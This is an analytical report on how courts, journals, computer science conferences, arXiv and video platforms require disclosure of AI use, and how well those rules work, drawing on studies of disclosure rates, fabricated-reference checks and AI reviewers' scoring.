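The court could also be more likely to detect false citations without relying on declarations. Courtready, a Canadian legal research company, used a program to compare the name of each case cited in nearly 2,500 of the Federal Court's own decisions with the code that identifies it. Staff then read the mismatches and found 38 errors, according to Mach (2026), in *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*. With a complete index, the same check on incoming documents should catch invented cases like the two in *Hussein*, but not the real case cited there for a point it did not support. Justice Fred Myers of Ontario's Superior Court would like such a check built into the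 filing portal, according to Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026). He said that sanctions in the United States had failed to deter lawyers from misusing AI.

### Ontario's certificate

Ontario's provincial courts instead require a verification certificate, whether or not anyone used AI. Since December 1, 2024, every factum, the document that sets out a party's legal argument, has needed a signed statement that the signer "is satisfied as to the authenticity of every authority cited in the factum". The rule mentions only the signature of a lawyer or someone the lawyer authorises, but Mondaq's *New legislative changes to Ontario's Rules of Civil Procedure* (2024) describes it as covering any party.

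Since everyone signs the same sentence, the signature doesn't show who used AI, and R falls to zero. A lawyer who checked a chatbot's cases can sign as comfortably as one who found them in a library. The rule also avoids arguments about definitions. Diner's example of the lawyer who asks AI for leading cases isn't a problem in Ontario, because she has to check those cases however she found them.

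A universal rule also makes violations easier to spot. When a Federal Court document has no declaration, the reader can't tell whether the filer broke the rule or had nothing to declare. Because every Ontario factum needs a certificate, a clerk can see that one is missing without knowing how the lawyer worked.

In *RSR Road Surface Recycling v. Bonnechere Excavating* (2026), a lawyer left the certificate out of a factum that AI had helped to write. His opponent could not find a quotation in the case he cited, and the lawyer admitted that he had confirmed the cases existed but had not read them. Pallett Valo's *AI Is Great* (2026) reports that Justice Hooper found the omission deliberate, since the lawyer could not certify what he had not verified. She refused to rely on the factum and let him argue only orally. He seems to have hesitated to sign a false certificate, but the requirement did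 not lead him to read the cases. Nobody appears to have acted on the missing certificate until the opponent questioned the quotation.

Hooper expected more than proof that the cases existed, but "authenticity" fits this poorly, because a real case remains authentic even when misquoted. Ontario's practice direction on AI fills part of the gap. According to Hull & Hull's *Artificial Intelligence and the Consolidated Civil Practice Directions* (2026), it treats mischaracterised cases and fabricated quotations as misuse and holds lawyers and litigants responsible for accuracy. The certificate's "is satisfied" is also weaker than Florida's statement that the authorities exist, because a lawyer who trusted a chatbot could claim to have been satisfied.

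Ontario's certificate covers only authorities, so unlike the Federal Court's notice, it doesn't address the evidence AI can invent or the documents it can mistranslate. It also doesn't show opponents which paragraphs to examine most closely. Lawyers who have never used AI must sign it too, and anyone who signs the same sentence on every factum may stop thinking about it. Losing the information about AI use matters less than it might seem, because the Federal Court received it at most four times in 2024.

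Some Canadian tribunals have combined the two approaches. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, whose refugee decisions the Federal Court reviews, has done so since September 7, 2026. Its *Practice notice* requires a party who used AI to create or materially change text to declare it and, in the same statement, name the person who verified the AI content and the authenticity of the cited authorities. The Ontario Land Tribunal adopted similar wording for hearings from March 30.

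This gives the reader more information than the Federal Court's declaration does, and identifies someone to hold responsible. But only AI users have to make the statement, so they can still avoid it by not disclosing their use. For a party who would not otherwise have checked the work, declaring honestly now means bearing both R and the burden of checking, which makes silence more attractive than under the Federal Court's rule. The board also forbids using AI to write a refugee claimant's personal story, so a claimant who has done that can't declare it without admitting a violation.

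## Journals that ask authors to disclose AI use

Scientific journals ask authors to disclose AI use, much as the Federal Court of Canada asks filers, and few authors report using it. Because journals publish the papers, researchers can search them for signs of AI use and compare the results with what authors declared.

### What the policies require

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations that many medical journals follow. Under ICMJE's *A. Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI tools to produce the work. Authors who used AI should describe how they used it in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the paper. They should not list a chatbot as an author, because it can't be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. Humans are responsible for anything AI contributed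 and should review it carefully. Hiding AI use may count as misconduct "in some circumstances", which the section doesn't specify. In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section, *V. Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, asking editors and reviewers as well as authors to disclose which AI tool they used and why.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, also rules out AI authors. In a position reprinted in one journal's *Generative AI Policy*, it adds that a program cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. In August 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE made "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)" a reason to retract a paper. It now recommends retracting papers that involve "any form of misrepresentation", and its other examples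 include fraud and identity theft.

COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) already listed failure to disclose a "major" competing interest as a reason to consider retraction. The quoted wording on AI has no such qualifier, so read literally, it would let an editor retract an accurate paper because the author didn't mention that a chatbot had polished the abstract.

Publishers write the declarations that authors sign. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, last updated in June 2026, recommends one that names the AI tool and the reason for using it. In it, authors also say that they "reviewed and edited the content as needed" and take full responsibility. The declaration is both a disclosure of AI use and a weak verification certificate, because "as needed" lets authors decide that no editing was needed. Unlike Ontario's certificate, which applies to everyone, it is only for authors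 who used AI.

Springer Nature sorts AI uses by risk. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) permits "green" uses such as polishing language. "Amber" uses, such as suggesting a statistical test or editing a text extensively, require disclosure and human verification. The policies forbid "red" uses, such as fabricating citations, handing peer review to a language model and passing off AI-generated conclusions as human ones.

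The JAMA Network, which publishes 13 medical journals, revised its rules on AI in August 2026. It reminds authors that they are responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, whether or not they used AI, as quoted in NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

### AI writing in 5.2 million papers

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2026. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure, so about 70% had a policy. They found none at the other 1,529. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

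To estimate how much AI writing the papers contained, He and Bu counted the adjectives in the papers' abstracts. Language models use some words much more often than human authors do. If a word appears in 1% of human abstracts, 11% of AI-written ones, and 3% of one month's abstracts, then about a fifth of that month's abstracts were probably written with AI. The actual method, maximum likelihood estimation, uses all the adjectives at once to find the mixture of human and AI text that best fits the counts. It produces an estimate for a group of papers and can't identify any single paper as AI-written.

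He and Bu checked the estimates in three other ways. A list of 110 typical AI words and a measure of words that had become unusually common both gave very similar trends (correlations of 0.94 and 0.98). The online detector ZeroGPT, which they ran on 30 abstracts from each month, agreed less well (0.66).

AI writing grew at similar rates in journals with and without a policy. He and Bu also compared the two groups by field, by the authors' countries and by how much of each journal was free to read, and none of the differences came close to statistical significance.

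Almost all of the policies allow AI writing, and a journal that asks authors to declare AI use isn't trying to stop them from using it, so this finding doesn't show that disclosure rules fail. He and Bu accept that prevention may not be the real aim. They also had no dates for the policies, so some papers in the "policy" group probably came out before their journal adopted a policy, which would hide any effect.

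### Seventy-six disclosures

He and Bu tested the rules more directly by counting disclosures. They searched the full text of 164,579 papers, including 75,172 published since 2023, for passages that mentioned AI tools. They then used a language model to classify whether each passage disclosed help with writing. Of the papers published since 2023, only 76 (0.1%) included such a disclosure.

Two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with an AI policy. About 70% of the journals had such a policy, so this is little evidence that a policy made disclosure more likely, though the sampled papers may not have been spread evenly across the journals.

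Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reported that one in 40 papers suspected of using AI discloses it. Both figures come from He and Bu, but they have different denominators. The 0.1% is the share of all papers since 2023, including those written without AI, that disclosed AI use. The one-in-40 figure covers only papers estimated to have used AI in the first quarter of 2025. In that quarter, 0.43% of all papers disclosed AI use, and multiplying by 40 gives an estimated AI share of about 17%.

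The ratio is rough. The sample contains only 4,513 full texts from 2025, so 0.43% amounts to 19 papers at most. About two-thirds of the full texts come from journals that make more than three-quarters of their articles free to read, because He and Bu could download those more easily. The method also estimates only a total, so there was no list of suspected papers to compare with the disclosures.

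A bigger problem is that the method can't distinguish papers drafted by a chatbot from those whose English it only polished, and many policies exempt light polishing. If 100 of the 170 papers had only exempt corrections, 70 needed a disclosure and four had one. The disclosure rate would then be about 6% rather than 2.5%, which is still very low. The search may also have missed some statements, because it covered the methods and acknowledgements sections, while Elsevier asks for a separate section before the references. He and Bu add that formulaic writing and writing by non-native English speakers can look like AI text.

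The method also misses some AI use that authors should report. *AI and the research assistant* examined economics working papers and found that about four in five disclosures detailed enough to classify mention work such as coding or data analysis, which does not affect the prose. A detector of AI-like writing flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use.

### When the submission form asks

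In April 2024, BMJ Group began requiring authors to answer questions about AI use when they submit a manuscript, so disclosure doesn't depend on their remembering the policy. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, found that authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 (5.7%) of the 25,114 research manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ journals by November. Most of these authors (87%) had used it to improve their writing.

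Since August 2023, the JAMA Network has required authors to state whether they used AI. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues reported in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors had declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts by May 2025. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) extended the count to October 2025 and reported a rate of 3.3% among more than 105,000 manuscripts. Over the whole period, the rate rose from 1.7% to 6.0%.

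| Source | Where authors disclosed | Papers | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | In the published paper | 75,172 published since 2023 | 0.1% overall; 0.43% in early 2025 |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | Compulsory questions at submission to BMJ journals | 25,114 submitted from April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
| *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* | Required answers at submission to JAMA Network journals | More than 105,000 submitted from August 2023 to October 2025 | 3.3% overall; 6.0% at the end |
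| *AI and the research assistant* | In economics working papers | Papers from July to October 2026 | About 20% |

The BMJ rate is more than 50 times He and Bu's overall rate, but the form probably doesn't account for the whole difference. The BMJ figure covers one field, includes manuscripts the journals later rejected, and counts any kind of AI use. He and Bu counted only help with writing, in papers from every field, including some written when ChatGPT was a few months old.

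Still, authors who see a direct question on a form can't say they forgot to disclose AI use, didn't know the policy or didn't know where to put the statement. An author who used AI and answers "no" has also made a false statement that an editor can hold against them. In the earlier model of disclosure, this can raise F, the penalty for hiding AI use, but it doesn't raise g, the chance that anyone finds out.

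Most authors who use AI apparently still answer "no". According to a summary of *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues), earlier studies put AI use among researchers at 28% to 76%. If the same share of BMJ manuscripts involved AI, about one in five authors who used it disclosed it at the low end of that range, and about one in thirteen at the high end. The real gap is probably smaller, because someone who uses AI at work may not have used it for a particular paper. Roy Perlis, a JAMA Network editor who led its study, still considers AI use "absolutely underreported".

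The author who fills in the form may honestly give a wrong answer because they don't know that a colleague used a chatbot for one section. In the BMJ data, each additional author lowered the odds of disclosure by about 1%, even though a larger team has more people who might have used AI.

The economics papers suggest that disclosure habits can change even without a form. Almost none of them disclosed AI use in early 2023, but about one in five did by the second half of 2026. Among those with AI-like prose, about one in eight disclosed it. That is much higher than the one in 40 in He and Bu's study, although the economics study used a different detector and covers a single field.

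### Why authors stay silent

Authors often can't tell what they have to declare. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot to improve the English in a paragraph, and it corrects a few uses of "a" and "the" and splits two long sentences. Elsevier exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, but not "substantive changes to sentence structure". *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026), Elsevier's explanation of the new rules, repeats the distinction without giving an example of either kind. The corrections to "a" and "the" are clearly exempt, but splitting the sentences may or may not count as a substantive change.

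Springer Nature's earlier advice, *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, told authors that AI-assisted copy editing "does not need to be declared". The current version, *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, says that it should be. But the same page lists polishing language as a green use and says that disclosing such uses "enhances trust and transparency", which makes disclosure sound optional. The STM Association, the publishers' trade association, classified AI uses in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), but left each publisher to decide which ones authors must declare.

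Many researchers decide for themselves what AI use to disclose. Avi Staiman, who has trained researchers across Europe in using AI, wrote on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen about an early-career researcher who doesn't report using AI for tasks he could have done himself. By that standard, a good writer could have a chatbot draft a whole paper without disclosing it.

Bradford reports in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that Alex Glynn, who studies undeclared AI use at the University of Louisville, wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends. Removing the exemption would make the duty to disclose clear, but editors would receive so many declarations about minor edits, such as punctuation, that they would have trouble spotting the ones about substance. Grammar checkers cause the same problem for judges.

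Researchers tell Staiman that they hide their AI use mainly out of fear, since a submission passes several editors and reviewers, and a single one who dislikes AI can get it rejected. His company, which edits and translates papers, is seeing a surge in requests to remove the traces of AI from texts. These authors are willing to pay for this even though most journals allow AI use.

Schilke and Reimann's trust experiments, described earlier, give this fear some basis. But they don't show how editors treat a scientific paper, and machine-learning experts applied no such penalty when judging abstracts.

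The JAMA figures are consistent with a penalty for disclosing AI use. Manuscripts rejected or withdrawn before review were more likely to include a disclosure than those accepted or sent back for revision. Editors may hold AI use against authors, or people with weaker papers may rely on AI more or be more willing to admit it. A journal could separate these explanations by showing the disclosures to a random half of its editors and comparing the two groups' decisions.

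If authors mainly feared personal blame, teams should disclose more readily than solo authors. *AI and the research assistant* found that papers with a disclosure had slightly more authors than other papers by the same economist, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Either the fear is weaker than Staiman's researchers suggest, or having co-authors doesn't relieve it.

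He and Bu describe authors' reluctance to disclose AI use as a "cautious approach". Glynn compares nondisclosure to hiding a conflict of interest and told Bradford, "I would describe it as a lie." That is fair when an author had a chatbot write the discussion section and answered "no" on the form, but too harsh when an author had a few sentences polished under an ambiguous rule.

### What journals do with disclosures

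Journals defend disclosure in several ways even though so few authors comply. Perlis argues that it makes authors "at least momentarily consider" that they are responsible for the whole article. If so, the benefit comes from asking the question, since authors who answer "no" also have to read it. Like the judges' orders, this reminder probably does little for people who already know the danger.

Disclosure also leaves a record that editors can search. If a popular tool turned out to distort translated medical terms, they could find the papers that named it and check them. He and Bu's statement would help because it lists the models they used, the tasks each one did and how people checked the results. But 31% of the BMJ authors who disclosed AI use didn't name the tool. And if only one in 40 papers with AI writing disclose it, the search would miss nearly all of them.

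COPE's new rule also means that an editor who can show that an author hid AI use may retract the paper without proving that its findings are wrong. Hidden use is hard to prove, because methods such as He and Bu's can't identify individual papers and Staiman calls AI text detectors notoriously unreliable. Unless the author confesses, an editor needs blatant evidence, such as a reference that doesn't exist. Elsevier already warns that fabricated references may lead to rejection, so the editor could act on those whether or not the author had disclosed anything. The new rule therefore matters most when AI use is obvious but nobody has found an error in the paper, and these are the retractions that do the least to protect readers.

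Journals have rarely acted even on obvious cases of undeclared AI use. Glynn (2024) analysed 768 examples in the academic literature. In a November 2025 update, he reported that journals had corrected an extremely small minority after publication, often inadequately. COPE had made its change only three months earlier, so its effect may not yet have shown.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of g. The journals in He and Bu's study published about 1.6 million papers in 2024. Suppose 10% of them, or 160,000, contained AI writing that the authors should have declared. Suppose also that these included all of Glynn's examples, and that journals corrected one in twenty of those examples, or 38 papers. An author who stayed silent would then have had about a one in 4,000 chance of a correction or retraction. In the earlier model, self-interested authors would disclose only if being caught were more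 than 4,000 times as bad for them as admitting the AI use. A retraction can badly damage a career, but even a slight fear of rejection would outweigh a risk that small.

Glynn concludes that publishers should enforce their policies wherever they can detect a violation. This would raise g mostly for careless authors who leave traces, and not for those who pay Staiman's company to clean up their text.

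A few journals no longer require disclosure. In January 2025, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions* did not ask about AI use because its office couldn't screen for it consistently. The *Journal of the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists* made disclosure optional and held authors solely responsible for any coding errors, incorrect facts or plagiarism from AI. American judges who rely on Rule 11 take a similar position.

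Journals can also use software to look for errors directly. Springer Nature's screening tools flagged around 25,000 papers for possible problems such as manipulated images, fabricated text or fake references, according to Research Information's *Springer Nature expands use of AI across publishing workflows*. A reader of Staiman's article proposed that authors submit their reference lists in a standard format so that a program could check whether each work exists. Like the links and attachments proposed for court filings, these lists could be checked by machine whether or not the author was honest about AI. Staiman replied that the more serious problems are in the data and results, which checking references would not catch.

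## Computer science conferences and arXiv

Computer science conferences can punish authors much faster than journals do. They decide on all their papers within a few months, and the organisers can reject a paper without a full review (desk rejection). Disclosure of AI use is also far more common at these conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found AI-use statements in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026, while He and Bu found them in 0.1% of journal papers.

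### What ICLR 2026 punished

In August 2025, ICLR set two rules for its 2026 conference. Authors had to disclose any use of a language model, both in the paper and on the submission form, and they were responsible for whatever the model produced. If a model introduced a substantial falsehood or plagiarised text, the authors had violated the code of ethics and ICLR could reject their paper. Even a paper produced entirely by AI needed a human author who could be held accountable.

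That November, after complaints about AI-written papers and reviews, ICLR announced that it would desk-reject papers that used language models extensively without disclosing it. The organisers used AI detectors only to decide which papers needed a closer look from the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing. They promised to act only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference, so undisclosed AI use that left no such evidence was unlikely to lead to rejection.

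Fabricated references were the easiest evidence to find. In its March 2026 retrospective, ICLR explains that a program extracted the references from submissions and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web. The program raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. An area chair therefore reviewed the flagged references, and the program chairs, who run the conference, then checked them all again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper, and authors could appeal.

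The organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed fabricated reference but didn't publish how many there were. They desk-rejected 779 papers for violations of any kind, compared with 19,525 valid submissions, so rejections for fabricated references can equal at most about 4% of valid submissions. Some authors withdrew their papers before the organisers could reject them. The Decoder describes a submission that cited invented works with "Jane Doe" as a co-author. After a reviewer noticed, the authors revised the references, but more errors surfaced and they withdrew the paper.

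Desk rejection deters strong authors more than weak ones. ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of submissions. An author with an 80% chance of acceptance loses a lot if an invented reference gets the paper rejected, but an author with a 5% chance loses almost nothing. Similarly, when courts dismiss cases over fake citations, the penalty does little to deter people with hopeless claims. Publicity may deter weak authors more, because ICLR's guidelines for 2027 keep rejected and withdrawn papers online with the authors' names.

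Two other large machine-learning conferences have also rejected many papers over AI use. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because 398 of their authors had broken the conference's AI rules when reviewing other people's work. The rejections also affected co-authors, who may not have known about the violations.

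NeurIPS went further than ICLR in relying on a detector. The organisers of its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results, worked with the detection company Pangram. They decided to desk-reject 178 submissions (18.4%) and asked for evidence of substantial human engagement in another 123. They ran their own analyses to rule out large numbers of false positives. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that an earlier disclosure could help authors whom a detector wrongly flags, because it puts the extent of their AI use on record before anyone accuses them. This gives honest authors a reason to be specific, though someone who expects to be flagged could write a misleading statement in advance.

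### Many statements, little information

Mohapatra and Pruthi examined 65 leading computer science conferences and found that 35 had disclosure policies. Most of these policies closely follow those of the field's professional societies, which have changed theirs only slightly since early 2023. None of the societies specifies which details a disclosure should contain.

Mohapatra and Pruthi then used a language model to extract and classify 13,867 statements, 12,577 from ICLR 2026 submissions and 1,290 from papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. At EMNLP, 40% of accepted papers had a statement. The researchers also asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it is to disclose AI help with each of 21 tasks, from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always necessary). The table compares some of the answers with what authors disclosed and with ICLR's new rules for 2027.

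| Task done with AI | How necessary disclosure is (1–5) | Share of ICLR 2026 statements | Share of EMNLP 2025 statements | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% | Required |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% | Required |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% | Recommended |
| Editing a paper for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% | Recommended |

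Authors mostly disclosed polishing, which the survey respondents thought least in need of disclosure. This doesn't prove that they hid anything more serious, since far more people use AI to polish text than to generate data. But because nearly everyone who discloses AI use mentions polishing, the disclosure does little to help reviewers decide which papers to examine closely. In the earlier model, R, the damage from admitting AI use, is close to zero for polishing. Authors lose almost nothing by disclosing it, so a high disclosure rate reveals little about whether they would disclose something embarrassing.

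Acceptance of responsibility, which 71% of the survey respondents expected to see, was also missing from 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR ones. Mohapatra and Pruthi find this concerning, but it matters less than it sounds, at least at ICLR, where the rules hold authors responsible whether or not they say so. It matters more when authors don't explain how they checked the AI's work, because no rule can supply that information.

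A statement can also include everything the respondents wanted and still be uninformative. The same three paragraphs appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common. They said that AI had helped with grammar and flow but had played no role in the research, and that the authors took full responsibility. Pangram's detector classified the paragraphs as AI-written. The statement may be true of many of the 95 papers, since polishing with AI is common, but a reader can't tell whether the authors thought about their own case or pasted in suitable text.

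### The form for ICLR 2027

Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a fill-in-the-blank template that combines a disclosure of AI use with a verification certificate. Authors list the important tasks for which they used AI, those for which they did not, and those that don't apply to the paper. They then state that they reviewed all AI-assisted work and explain how (for example, two authors tested the generated code). Finally, they accept responsibility for the content.

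ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* includes an example statement with nearly the same wording for 2027, when every paper must contain an AI-use section. Authors don't have to follow the example exactly, so they can leave out how they checked the work. ICLR requires disclosure for 12 kinds of task, including forming hypotheses, helping with proofs and interpreting results, and recommends it for 16 others. A falsehood that a model introduces "might lead to desk rejection".

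The survey respondents saw the least need for authors to list what they had *not* used AI for, but this may be the most useful part of the template because it makes authors say something specific enough to disprove. "We have not used generative AI tools to interpret results" is false if a co-author pasted the results into a chatbot and copied its explanation, and the organisers could penalise the false statement. They would still have to discover that it was false, but honest authors also have to check each item with their co-authors.

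The new form seems to have changed what people write. In most of the 160 statements that Leysen and colleagues sampled from ICLR 2027 submissions, authors accept responsibility, compared with only 23% of ICLR statements a year before. Leysen and colleagues also sorted the statements by the most substantial work AI had done on each paper. In 61 papers this was help with writing or similar tasks, in 37 it was code, in 37 it was research help such as feedback on experimental design, and in 24 an AI agent had done research work largely on its own. None of the authors said they had used no AI. Some of the change probably comes from better AI tools rather than the form, because agents could do much more research by September 2026 than a year earlier.

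The list of tasks has gaps, though. ICLR requires authors to disclose AI help to "implement methods" but only recommends disclosing help to "create or edit software code". In machine learning, implementing a method usually means writing code, so an author could choose either category. The list also omits how much of each task the AI did. An author who asked a chatbot for comments on an experimental design and one who let an agent design the whole experiment can both list "design or provide feedback on research methodology or experiments". This difference mattered to Mohapatra and Pruthi's respondents, whose ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision and fell by almost as much when the human did most of it and checked the AI closely.

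### AI reviewers and the reward for understating

An author who let an agent run the experiments may have good reason to use that vagueness, especially if an AI system will help review the paper. At AAAI-26, another large conference, the committee members who made decisions saw an AI-written review of every fully reviewed paper. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* allows AI only to assist human reviewers. Reviewers who use it to write or edit any part of a review must also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model.

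The six AI reviewers in Leysen and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, scored papers from 0 to 10. When authors disclosed AI help with writing, code or research, average scores were between 0.07 points lower and 0.13 points higher than when they stated that they had used no AI. These results don't rule out a small penalty for disclosure, but they make a penalty of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

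According to the statement about an agent, the agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the main text, and the authors had reviewed each step. Google's Gemini 4 Argon lowered its rating by 0.48 points when asked only for a score and by 0.32 when it wrote a review first. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lowered its rating by 0.19 and 0.13 points respectively. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text, also applied a significant penalty. The other three reviewers showed no significant penalty for this statement, though two of them penalised some versions that named the agent's model, such as ChatGPT.

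With all six, the statement that AI had done all the work lowered papers' scores more, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points on average. It was also the only statement admitting AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility, so the reviewers may have been reacting partly to that omission.

These penalties are mostly small, but a small one can matter for a paper near the cutoff. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers ranked highest by a single AI reviewer. They then changed the statement in one accepted paper at a time to the one about an agent. With the three reviewers that penalised that statement, the change caused 8% to 18% of accepted papers to be rejected, beyond those that a second review would have rejected anyway. One of the five estimates in that range was not statistically significant. When the conference ranked papers by Jev's average predicted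 rating, the figure was 77%, because that average can fall between the form's six levels and many accepted papers were only just above the cutoff. Real conferences use several reviewers and an area chair, which may reduce the effect.

Suppose an author's paper is good enough for this simulated conference and the only penalty for being caught is losing the acceptance. If disclosing the agent lowers the chance of acceptance by 8 to 18 percentage points, the author does better by hiding it unless the chance of being caught is at least 8% to 18%. That chance is probably lower, because ICLR enforces its rules on papers mainly by looking for invented references, which don't show who ran an experiment. The author may not even need to lie, since "assisted" is vague enough to cover an agent's work and few real statements about agents were as blunt as the one in the experiment.

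A reviewer might reasonably trust an agent's experiments less, particularly when there is no time to rerun them. Leysen and colleagues reply that doubt should lead the reviewer to examine the evidence, code and data, whereas the AI reviewers lowered their scores without checking any of these. The penalty could also lead authors to stop reporting their use of agents, and reviewers would then no longer know where to look.

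Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could collect AI-use statements without showing them to AI reviewers. This would remove the penalty and keep a record that organisers could use if they later found a problem. ICLR can't easily do this because it requires the statement in the paper itself. Mohapatra and Pruthi make a similar suggestion for human reviewers, but only for disclosures of language help, which can reveal that an author is not a native English speaker.

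### arXiv's ban and its monthly limit

Researchers post papers on arXiv before peer review, and the site has volunteer moderators instead of referees. It requires authors to report significant use of generative AI and holds each author responsible for a paper's entire content. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote in a post quoted by the AI-detection company GPTZero that this responsibility applies "irrespective of how the contents were generated".

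On May 14, 2026, Dietterich announced a penalty for authors who post AI output without checking it. 404 Media quoted him as saying that the penalty is a one-year ban from arXiv, after which a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will post them. The rule applies only when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check the output. Such evidence includes invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to replace made-up numbers in a table with real ones. A section chair must confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web.

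The ban punishes failure to check the work rather than the use of AI, and disclosing AI use is no defence. Dietterich reasons that after finding evidence of this failure, "we can't trust anything in the paper". This is sensible, since looking up a reference is one of the easiest checks, and an author who skipped it probably skipped harder ones too. But looking for fake references misses unchecked papers whose references happen to be real. For example, if one unchecked paper in five contains a fake reference, even a perfect reference checker misses the other four. Checking references also becomes less informative once authors run the same kind of checker before submitting, because clean references then show only that they ran it.

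CERN Courier (2026) interviewed arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, two months later. He said that arXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect papers and that readers can report any it misses. He described a more lenient process after a ban than Dietterich had. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and "in a number of cases" they must first submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible, but if one member of a large collaboration posted a bad paper, it would leave the main punishment to the collaboration rather than suspend thousands of physicists. Some people have listed a collaboration as an author without telling it.

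arXiv doesn't appear to have published how many authors it has suspended, so the ban's effect is hard to judge. Research-integrity experts welcomed it but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on such a scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Sigurðsson said the main difficulty is the work of testing and installing detection tools, which soon become outdated as AI improves and authors adapt.

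The ban did not stop the growth in submissions. arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the September papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On October 1, arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month and three active ones at a time. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap and says that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers.

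The limit was the latest of several attempts to control volume. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not been peer reviewed, and in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one (Gault, 2026). The first measure missed most AI-generated papers. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Antoniak (2026) found that AI-generated text was more common in review articles than in other papers, but that the other papers included almost six times as many AI-generated ones.

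Unlike an attestation, a cap works even if authors lie about AI or never check anything. It suits the problem Dietterich described to Gault, in which a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up much of the moderators' time. ICLR has also introduced caps for 2027: nobody can be an author of more than 20 submissions, and people who have never published at a major conference in the field can submit only one. But a cap of two papers blocks a careful author's third paper as well as a careless author's, and it still lets the careless author submit two.

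In October, the first month of arXiv's limit, the server received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September. The total might have risen faster without the limit, and it doesn't show whether the most prolific authors submitted less. Research groups may also have avoided the limit by taking turns uploading papers. If the limit counts only the person who uploads a paper, a group of ten can still post 20 a month this way.

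## Labels for AI-made content on online platforms

Video and social media platforms collect statements about AI use so that they can show viewers a provenance label, whereas courts, journals and conferences collect them mainly for the people who will judge the work. Platforms also rely less on these statements than judges or editors do, because many AI tools now mark the files they produce, and a platform's software can sometimes use those marks to add the label even if the uploader doesn't disclose AI use.

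### How a label gets onto a post

Suppose a travel company uses AI to generate a realistic clip of a surfer in Maui and uploads it to YouTube. The company must tap "Yes" under "AI use" in the upload form. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* says this adds a label, which may appear on the video player if the content is photorealistic. For animated or other non-photorealistic content, the label may appear only in the expanded description, which viewers have to open.

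Even if the company taps "No", YouTube can label the clip when it comes from YouTube's own AI tools, when YouTube's systems detect AI, or when the file contains C2PA metadata. C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that sets a standard for recording how a file was made. An AI tool that follows the standard records in the file that it generated the image and digitally signs that record. Fortune (2024) describes these records as tamper-evident, meaning anyone who inspects the file can tell if somebody has changed it.

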